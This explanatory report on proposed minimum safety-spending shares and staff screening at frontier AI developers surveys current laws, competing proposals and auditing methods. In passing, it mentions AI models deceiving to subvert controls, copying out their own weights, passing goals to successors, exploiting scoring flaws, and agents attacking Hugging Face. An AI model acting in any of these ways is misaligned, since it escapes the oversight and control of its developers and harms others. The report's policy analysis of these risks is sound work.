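# Mandatory safety spending and staff security screening at frontier AI companies

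## What the two requirements are and why they are proposed

Mandatory safety spending and mandatory staff security screening are two kinds of rule under discussion for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A minimum safety share would require a developer to devote at least a set percentage of its spending or computing power to safety. Personnel screening would require it to check a person's identity, history and vulnerabilities before giving them access to sensitive systems. Some versions repeat the checks throughout employment, which is called continuous evaluation. As of December 2026, no AI law appears to set a minimum safety share, and the bills on screening would mostly have companies submit reports. Much of the evidence on either rule is therefore indirect and comes from economic models and other regulated industries, with some from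 the conduct of AI companies.

Compute is the computing power, measured in chip time or in operations, that a company uses to train, study and run its models. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel for months. Chip time is still scarce inside these companies. A team that wants to run experiments on a large model needs hours that another team could use to train the next one.

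Training produces a set of model weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of these numbers or more. Anyone who copies the files that contain them can run the model on their own hardware without having paid to train it.

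Capability research is meant to make models more able, for instance at writing software. Safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause harm, for instance by testing whether a model would help a novice produce a pathogen, or by building monitors that catch a model acting against instructions. The two overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce abuse and also makes it a far more useful assistant. A gain in ability from work counted as safety research is called a capability spillover. Such spillovers make it harder to decide which work belongs in a safety budget.

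If a law set the safety share at 10 percent, a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips would have to give safety research at least as much running time each year as 10,000 of those chips provide, and keep records to prove it. If the law counted money instead, and the company spent $20 billion a year, it would have to spend at least $2 billion of that on safety. A company could meet the money version but fail the chip version by paying its safety team generous salaries and giving it very little chip time. The screening rule would apply to, for example, an engineer joining the team that stores the weights. Before giving her access to the storage system, the company would confirm her identity, check her past employment and criminal record, and ask about debts and foreign ties that someone could use to pressure her.

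### Input requirements and outcome requirements

Both rules are input requirements, which govern the money, compute or vetted staff that a company puts in. An outcome requirement governs the result. A hospital regulator, for example, can require a certain number of nurses per patient (an input) or cap the number of infections that patients catch on the ward (an outcome). For AI, an outcome requirement might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with an element of this kind. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to stop unsafe models. Use of that power would depend on how dangerous the model is, regardless of how much its developer had spent on safety.

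The case for regulating inputs rests on the difficulty of measuring outcomes. If regulators could measure outcomes well, they would have little reason to regulate inputs, because the public cares about harm rather than budgets, and a company free to choose its methods has a reason to find cheap ones that work. The New York Act is concerned with incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Such incidents are rare, and a regulator who waited to count them would learn of each failure only after it had happened. Tests before release are the obvious substitute, but they can miss a dangerous ability if the testers fail to draw it out, and a capable model may behave differently under test. The New York State Senate's text addresses the broader problem of misleading models by requiring a developer to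 report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, if the conduct shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Insider theft is even harder to count, because a company that has seen no theft may have honest staff, good screening, or thefts it has not detected.

Inputs, by contrast, leave invoices, chip logs and personnel files that an inspector can read. But an input is only a proxy for the outcome the regulator wants. A developer can meet a 10 percent safety share by doing poor research or by labeling work it would have done anyway as safety, and an employee who passed every check can still steal the model weights. An input requirement is worth imposing only if more of the input lowers the risk and companies cannot easily fake it. Neither condition is guaranteed for a safety share or for screening.

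### Why companies might do too little on their own

The case for a minimum share starts from the fact that a developer bears the whole cost of its safety work, while most of the people the work protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. For example, if $100 million of extra safety work would lower the expected damage from a company's models by $500 million, but only $50 million of that damage would have fallen on the company through lawsuits and lost business, the work would return five times its cost to society but only half its cost to the company. A company that considers only its own finances would therefore not do the work.

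Competition discourages developers from spending on safety. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute, and proper safety work takes 20. If both do the work, each trains its next model with 80 units and neither gains on the other. If only one does it, that company trains with 80 units against its rival's 100 and may lose customers and investors. When staying ahead matters enough, each does better by skipping the work, whatever the other decides, even if both would prefer that both did it. Managers who sincerely want to spend more face the same disadvantage. A rule that binds both companies removes it, so a developer could consistently support a mandatory share for safety while declining to adopt one alone.

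This reasoning supports requiring developers to spend more on safety, but it doesn't show why the share should be 10 percent rather than 3 or 30. Liability, reputation and business customers who will not buy an unreliable model already push developers to spend something on safety. The argument also assumes that the rule reaches every serious competitor, whereas a share imposed in one country leaves a foreign rival with its full 100 units. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the record clearly shows that voluntary restraint gives way under pressure. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. But ARI is arguing for binding federal standards, and a company may abandon a commitment for reasons other than competition, such as having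 drafted it badly.

Screening addresses insider threats, which would exist even if a company had no rivals. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. Defences against outside hackers do little to prevent this, because the person needs the access to do their job. The weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train can fit on a few storage drives. Once a copy leaves the company, the company cannot get it back, and whoever holds it can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An employee who can edit training data or code might also sabotage a model by planting a hidden behaviour in it, or switch off the monitoring meant to detect such behaviour. One person may be able to do any of this alone unless the company divides up access.

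Companies have more reason of their own to screen staff than to spend on safety, because model weights are among their most valuable property. Theft still creates an externality, since the developer loses its lead but other people suffer whatever the thief does with the model. Checks also slow down hiring, so a company that screens alone is at a disadvantage against rivals competing for the same few researchers. Background checks cannot address every insider threat. The EU's Code of Practice counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company as one, as Kodama and Chen note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for lab staff published by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

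### The laws that already bind frontier developers

Neither rule would arrive on empty ground. Four sets of law already apply to frontier developers or will soon do so.

| Law | Whom it covers | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, and smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates | Code since August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity, incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
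| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Public framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | January 1, 2027 | As in California, with registration and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | As in New York, with a yearly independent audit |

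All three state laws require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and then hold the developer to it. The framework describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also requires an outside audit. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, along with a detailed assessment of its internal controls.

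The EU's AI Act states the duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance by other means. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already judged safe.

The lower European threshold covers more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts three models above 10²⁶ operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts rely on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026. The first figure is probably too low, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar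 en 72 horas* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York, but none of the three models is Anthropic's.

By early December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months. New York's was weeks from taking effect, and the state's registration portal had been open since November 10. The governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, though it might still override some state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade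 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is largely true of the state laws. If a company writes a weak framework that covers every required subject, and then follows it, it is hard to show that the company has broken them. The complaint is less fair to the EU, whose Act requires developers to mitigate the risks they find. But even there, a developer that signs the Code sets its own security goal, subject to a minimum that includes insider threats, and must then take measures adequate to meet that goal.

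None of the four sets a numerical share of spending for safety. New York and Illinois each list ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds and the security of weights, but a safety budget is not one of them. The EU Code calls for appropriately resourced risk management teams and gives no figure. New York charges large developers "pro rata shares", but these cover the state's costs of administering the Act, not the developers' safety work.

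## Proposals for a minimum share of spending or compute on safety

The most prominently backed proposal is for major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that October that the first version's authors included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate. *Science* published the final text in May 2024.

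They propose a minimum because they consider safety research neglected. They estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications deal with safety, and they argue that training bigger models will not be enough to solve some problems. For example, models can produce false but convincing output and behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Until research solves such problems, a careful developer must either build systems it cannot be sure are safe or fall behind rivals who are willing to build them. However, a count of publications is weak evidence about company budgets because companies do much of their research in private.

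Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for the one-third share. They say only that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is loose, because safety would get half as much as capability research if the other two thirds all went to the latter. The figure is best read as a statement about priorities. It is also easier to meet than it looks, because qualifying work ranges from tests for dangerous capabilities to reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and a company may already do a good deal of this for commercial reasons.

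The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, made the same request twice. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the statement from the October 2023 meeting near Oxford. It called on leading developers to make a "minimum spending commitment" of one third of their AI R&D, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in March 2024, repeated the figure for developers and government funders. These statements add little independent support, since six of the *Science* paper's co-authors signed the one from Oxford. None of the three texts proposes a law to enforce the share. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to mandate incident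 reporting and access for outside auditors, but on spending they only appeal to companies and funders.

### Minimum shares of compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes much closer to a rule that a government could impose. It gives two example minimums, both based on compute instead of money. At least 70 percent of a company's compute would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25 percent would have to go to safety research that the company publishes or to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for training the next model and all other capability research.

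The proposal aims to slow AI development, especially once AI can fully automate software engineering, because its authors fear that progress could then become too fast to control. Most of the slowdown would come from the customer floor, since chips answering customers' questions cannot train a new model, though they still earn the company money. The proposal would also bar companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outsiders. Otherwise, a developer could have a friendly customer use its models to produce training data and send the results back.

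The safety floor then directs some of the freed compute to safety research, some of which needs a lot of compute to run experiments or the systems that monitor other models. The authors would start the floor at around 5 percent, low enough to do no great harm if companies secretly spent all of it on capability research. They would raise it towards 25 percent only once the arrangement seemed to produce safety results without advancing capabilities much. For an immediate pilot, they suggest between 5 and 20 percent. All these figures are tentative, and the authors say they spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals.

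Requiring a quarter of compute is a heavier demand than requiring a third of the R&D budget, because the quarter is a share of all the company's chips, including those that serve customers. The table applies both proposals to a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips. The company starts with the split that the economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes for a developer working at full speed. For simplicity, the table treats the R&D budget as consisting only of chips.

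| Rule | Serving customers | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (Gan's assumed split) | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| One third of R&D for safety | 45,000 | 18,300 | 36,700 |
| 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety | 70,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

The one-third rule would cut this company's capability research by about a quarter, and the AI Futures floors would cut it by nine tenths. The 5 percent starting floor would not require the company to reallocate any chips, but it would have to begin publishing its safety work. Real companies may be further from the floors than this one. According to Gan, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. If its chips are divided in the same proportions as its spending, that company would have to raise the share serving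 customers from at most 27 percent to 70 percent.

### Proposals that name no percentage

A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, covers automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It proposes that the government identify which activities of this kind are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that passed a threshold would be given incentives to move compute and talent out of the dangerous work. They could use those resources to serve customers, build new applications, or do research that makes models safer or society more resilient.

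IFP prefers a trigger because the evidence is unsettled. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its latest models improved faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Slowing AI down also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical treatments. IFP therefore wants measures that cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never appears. A 5 percent floor might meet that standard, but floors of 25 or 70 percent would not.

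A trigger works only if somebody notices in time that a company has passed it, and input requirements are attractive precisely because danger is hard to measure. IFP also lists as an open question whether the US government should try to influence where the resources end up. Its 23 recommendations are preparatory, covering matters such as disclosure, government expertise and technology for verifying how companies use their chips, and none would require companies to spend a set share on safety.

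Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already commit to giving the people who manage systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) resources appropriate to that risk, including staff, money and computing power. The closest the Code comes to defining "appropriate" is a general principle in its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. But that principle is about methods, and a company could use state-of-the-art methods with a team of any size.

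An inspector can check a fixed share by dividing a company's safety spending or compute by its total. The Code's duty is harder to enforce, because the EU's AI Office would have to show that a company's safety team had too few people or chips for the risks its models pose. The company could answer that its models are less dangerous than the Office thinks, or that its team is unusually efficient. But the Code's duty grows with the danger, so a company whose new model could help someone build a biological weapon might need to spend far more than any share a legislature would set, while a company with a harmless model might need to spend very little.

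### Objections to a fixed share

The most basic objection is that spending doesn't guarantee safety. Even a company that spends in good faith may achieve little if nobody yet knows how to solve the hard problems. Bengio and colleagues concede that technical work may not solve the main problems in time. AI Futures adds that a regulator will know less than the company about which work is safety research and which is capability research.

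One reasonable reply is that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of these problems, so more effort has a fair chance of finding something. Another is that if companies had to publish whatever they did with their safety compute, they would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because competitors would get the results for free. I think these replies justify trying a modest minimum share, but not relying on it.

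Bengio and colleagues, the best-known advocates of a minimum share for safety, also want each developer to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its plans keep risk within limits the government has set.

A single percentage will also suit some companies badly. Suppose two developers have 100,000 chips each. One uses 90,000 to serve customers, and the other uses 90,000 for research. A rule requiring 25 percent of all compute to go to safety would force the first company to turn paying users away, although it trains very little. The second could comply and still put 65,000 chips into capability research. Counting only R&D compute would fix this, but companies would then argue about what counts as R&D.

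A regulator could respond by adjusting the share to each company's circumstances, and AI Futures would at least let the government change the floors as it measures how capable models have become. But if the share depends on a judgment about how risky a company is, an official can use that judgment to punish a disfavoured company. This is much harder to do with a ratio that applies to everyone. AI Futures also expects bribery to be easier to catch when the rule is this clear.

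Another worry is that companies may treat the minimum as a maximum. If the law requires 10 percent, a company that spends 15 percent has to justify the extra 5 to its investors, and it can easily answer calls to spend more by saying that it complies with the law. A government can raise the minimum over time, but if it does so whenever companies exceed it, they have a reason to hide how much they spend.

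A subsidy avoids this problem because it rewards additional spending at any level. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes ARI's proposal for a 25 percent tax credit on safety research. A developer could claim it only if it spent more than in the previous year and published the findings. The incentive may be weaker than it sounds, because in Haykel's example a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research exempts $10 million of income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, that saves $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what the company spent. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

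Foreign competition is a harder problem, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has room to slow down for a while. It estimates that the United States leads China in capability by roughly four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. It thinks much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign states, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

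These are all the authors' own estimates. Even if they are right, they support a temporary slowdown of about a year, whereas a spending law would normally stay in force indefinitely. So the reply works better for a small minimum, which gives up little of the lead, than for the 70 and 25 percent that the authors have in mind. Publication adds another difficulty, since Chinese developers can read whatever American companies have to publish, including any capability gains in it.

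Finally, safety research may be limited more by talent than by money. If only a few hundred people can do it well, a law that triples safety budgets may mostly raise their salaries. A compute floor is less exposed to this problem than a spending floor, because companies cannot meet it by paying people more, but the extra compute is of little use without researchers who know which experiments to run.

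Companies can enlarge the pool of safety researchers by moving people from capability work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capability work. AI systems may also take over some of the research. IFP describes a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 percent in about the same time. This was a single project with a measurable score, which many safety problems lack. Still, if similar results hold more widely, compute will increasingly limit safety research, strengthening the case for reserving some of it. The shortage of talent is therefore mainly a reason to raise the required minimum gradually.

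### Rules that leave spending to the company

Several proposals would regulate what a developer achieves and let it decide what to spend. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish. The plan would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five areas of risk, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The state laws largely leave that second judgment to the company.

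ARI addresses the floor-and-ceiling problem by letting the required margin of safety rise but never fall. When one developer shows that a stronger measure is feasible, the regulator can require it of every developer in the next cycle. A developer that invests in safety can raise its rivals' obligations, so it has less to lose by doing more than the law requires. However, the regulator has to know what adequate safety looks like, which takes much more knowledge than checking a percentage.

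Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee.
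- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to build the next generation.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

None of these principles sets a safety budget, and neither did the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. But the waiting period would still affect resources because, according to Diario TI, developers could use the new model for safety work while they wait. For two or three months, safety researchers would have a tool that capability researchers could not use, and no one would have to calculate a percentage of spending or compute.

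Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover. The company already follows some of them voluntarily, so they would probably cost it less than they would cost its rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company could not game. So a company that wants to do the minimum can write an empty report as easily as it can relabel other spending as safety spending.

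Requiring insurance is another way to let companies decide how much to spend on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer could charge careless companies more and pay for research that benefits all its members. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he accepts that insurers in other fields have often underpriced risk or settled for superficial compliance checks.

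The AI Futures authors would rather cap risk than fix shares of compute, if the government could run the system well. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to stay below a limit, for example about 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent they think the United States could achieve on its own. Over 36 months it would reach 66 percent. A monthly limit therefore has to get stricter if development slows down, or the extra time will increase the total risk.

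They prefer the cap for two reasons. A constant share of compute provides most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A cap also rewards a company for withdrawing a model that it catches trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, which is the right response. A compute floor gives the company no particular reason to do this.

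However, the cap would depend on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessors against a company it disliked. The paper also acknowledges that a limit on near-term risk may do little for long-term research, because a company can keep this month's risk low without studying how to control the models of several years from now. A safety floor would fund that research whatever the assessors concluded, which is a reason to keep a modest floor even under a cap.

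## How safety spending could be defined and audited

A law that sets a safety share has to define which work counts as safety, what total to divide it by, and whether to count money, chips or people. Companies can currently leave all of this vague. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. The efforts he lists include studying and addressing the risks, but also informing the public and advocating regulation, and he gives no total. This wording is acceptable in an essay, but an auditor could not test the claim because the fraction might refer to money, chips or working hours and might include lobbying.

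### What counts as safety

Alignment research, dangerous-capability tests, information security and misuse filters could all reasonably count as safety spending. Alignment research is work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Misuse filters are programs that block customers' requests and model answers that look dangerous.

Some of this spending also serves the business. A test of hacking ability, for example, also measures how good the model is at programming. The cost of filters grows with the number of requests, so a company that doubles its sales will report about twice as much spending on them, although each request gets the same protection as before.

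A company's measured safety spending depends heavily on which categories count. Suppose a company spends $25 billion a year, including $10 billion on research. It spends $300 million on alignment, $400 million on testing, $500 million on security and $800 million on misuse filters. The table adds the categories one at a time.

| Work counted as safety | Total | Share of research budget | Share of all spending |
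|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $300 million | 3% | 1.2% |
| + dangerous-capability tests | $700 million | 7% | 2.8% |
| + information security | $1.2 billion | 12% | 4.8% |
| + misuse filters | $2 billion | 20% | 8% |

Under a law requiring companies to spend 10 percent of their research budget on safety, this company would comply only if security counted. A broad definition would also let it swap one kind of safety work for another. Under a 20 percent minimum covering all four categories, it could close its alignment team and spend the $300 million on more filtering. Separate minimums for each category would prevent this but make it harder for the company to move money to wherever the danger is greatest.

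Even within a category, it can be unclear how much of a cost to count. Anthropic has begun to require that staff train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If such a cluster cost $1 billion and an ordinary one would have cost $900 million, only the extra $100 million should count as security spending. But because the company never bought the ordinary cluster, the auditor would have to rely on an estimate of its price, which the company has a reason to understate.

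Some safety measures hardly appear in a budget. Mynavi News also reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. A delay like this could cost a company more in lost business than it spends on alignment research in a year, but it would not count toward a spending requirement.

### The total and the unit

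Research spending is the natural total to measure safety spending against if the aim is to keep safety research in proportion to capability research, but a company can reduce its reported research spending by reclassifying some of it. If the company in the example reclassified $2 billion of capability research as product engineering, its alignment, testing and security work would rise from 12 to 15 percent of the research budget.

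The 20 percent figure in the table has another flaw, which is that it includes the cost of misuse filters as a share of the research budget. These filters run while customers use the model, so their cost probably belongs to the $15 billion that the company spends outside research. If a company had enough customers, the figure could exceed 100 percent. A consistent rule would either leave filters out or divide by all spending.

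A company has less room to manipulate its total spending, which has to match its accounts. However, the total includes advertising, offices and the chips used to answer customers' questions. A company that doubled its advertising would have to do more safety research, for no good reason. Setting the requirement as a share of all compute, as the AI Futures Project's floors do, avoids the advertising problem but still counts the compute used to serve customers.

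The unit matters just as much. Suppose the $10 billion research budget consists of $2 billion for 2,000 staff and $8 billion for chips, and that the alignment team has 200 people who cost $200 million and use $100 million of chip time. The team then accounts for 10 percent of the research staff, 3 percent of the research budget and 1.25 percent of the research compute, and a company that could choose its unit would report the share of staff.

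When experiments on large models are the main constraint on a safety team, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are a better measure of what the team can do. But a new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a company could meet a minimum number of chip-hours by giving its safety team its oldest chips. A rule could prevent this by weighting each chip-hour by the number of operations the chip can perform per second.

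Headcount is the easiest number to collect and probably the easiest to fake, since a company can change job titles without changing the work. Transfers are more informative. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), pretraining and inference teams. If capability teams really lost those people, the company gave up some capability work. Headcount will also become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because a team of ten with thousands of agents may do more work than a team of a hundred without them.

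### Capability spillover

Spending on training with human feedback cannot be classed as only safety or only capability spending. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training a model with human feedback can make it much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A company could reasonably count all, half or none of the cost of that work as safety spending.

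The same ambiguity affects current projects. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. In these environments, a model practices tasks and a program scores the results. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Fixing the flaw should make the model more honest, but also better at the task, which is what customers pay for.

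Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine them into a single capability score for each model. This statistical method finds the weighted combination of test results that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how closely each safety test correlated with the capability score. A correlation near 1 would mean that more capable models almost always scored as safer.

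Scores on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with models' capability and training compute. One of these tests was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Other tests correlated only weakly with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models rated worse on safety because they had more of this knowledge. A company could therefore improve its results on some safety tests just by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

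Based on the study, auditors could count a project as safety research only if it improves a safety measure by more than the gain in capability would predict. This rule would catch crude relabelling, but it can't settle every case, because a correlation across models doesn't show what any particular project contributed. A high correlation also doesn't make a test worthless, since a model that knows more may really be more truthful. The rule would exclude research on problems that have no good test, including some of the most important ones. The models in the study are also more than two years old, so its exact figures are a poor guide to today's systems.

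To estimate the effect of its floors, later work by the AI Futures Project assumes, without measuring it, that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety research advances capability as much as spending another 5 percent directly on capability research. That would double the effective amount of capability research under its floors. Gan also treats the size of the spillover as unknown to the regulator when it writes the rule.

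The AI Futures Project suggests that, as an alternative to publication, auditors verify that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor according to those gains. This treats overlap as a matter of degree, which is more realistic than classifying each project as either safety or capabilities. But the auditors would have to predict how valuable an idea will be before anyone has used it.

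### Job logs and chip accounting

The cheapest way to check a compute floor is to use records that companies already need. Thousands of researchers share the chips, so a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to them. It can record who started each job, its project, how many chips it used and for how long. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so a 10 percent floor would require jobs labelled as safety to use at least 87.6 million.

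An auditor can check a company's total computing against chip purchases, electricity bills and invoices from cloud providers, which makes it hard to hide a large cluster. It's much harder to check whether the computing labelled as safety work was used for safety. According to earlier research that Gan cites, chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Neither method can distinguish safety work from capability work, because training a model to refuse questions about pathogens looks much the same from the outside as training it to solve equations.

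In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chips may run a safety experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. An inspector therefore cannot check safety compute by visiting a separate data centre, and may have only the labels in the log to tell the two uses apart.

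A company could cheat by labeling capability jobs as safety work. It could also meet the floor without producing any research by running large, pointless experiments at night, when fewer customers need the chips. More subtly, it could train a model for safety experiments, label the job accurately at the time, and later use the model as the base of a commercial product.

Random sampling would catch some mislabelled jobs. Suppose 5 percent of a company's safety chip-hours went to mislabelled jobs, and an auditor chose 200 chip-hours at random and read the code and results of the jobs that used them. The chance of missing every mislabelled job would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. If only 1 percent of the chip-hours went to mislabelled jobs, the chance would be about 13 percent. The auditor would sample chip-hours rather than jobs because one huge job may use more compute than a thousand small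 ones. However, the calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise capability research, which is often difficult.

Storing the logs costs very little. The main expense is paying experts to read the code, and the company also takes a risk by showing outsiders its most valuable secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the reading, because the company can wipe an AI auditor's memory after it reports its result. It also mentions devices that monitor the traffic between chips, although a careless design could expose customers' private data. The group thinks a domestic rule could work without these devices because it doubts that companies would physically tamper with their own data centres.

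AI auditors would solve the secrecy problem but might not be reliable enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an investigation by three outside researchers into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had so much material and so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor who relied on agents like these to classify a year of jobs would need people to check many of the results.

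### Financial audits

A financial auditor would see payroll, contracts, invoices and the company's rules for dividing shared costs between teams. Auditors already do this kind of work for large companies, so checking a schedule of safety spending as well would probably add little to the cost of the audit. The auditor could confirm, for example, that the alignment team has 200 people and that the company paid them, but would need help from someone who understands machine learning to find out what they worked on.

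Shared costs offer the best opportunity for cheating. Chips are the largest research expense in the example, and the company sets the price its teams are charged for using them. If an hour on a chip costs the company $2 and it charges the alignment team $4, the team's $100 million of chip time becomes $200 million, and alignment spending rises from 3 to 4 percent of the research budget without any extra experiments. (This assumes the company charges other teams $100 million less, so the total stays at $10 billion.) An auditor can prevent this by insisting that the company charge every team the same price.

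Other tricks are harder to rule out. A company could charge part of its executives' salaries to safety because they attend safety meetings, or sign a three-year security contract in December and count all of it in the current year. It could also donate to a nonprofit it controls. The AI Futures floor accepts donations of compute, so an auditor would have to check that the recipients are independent.

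If payments to auditors and other outside evaluators count as safety spending, a company can move closer to its required minimum by paying them more, and the evaluators benefit from a generous reading of the rule. Excluding these fees from the safety total would avoid this with little downside.

### Embedded evaluators

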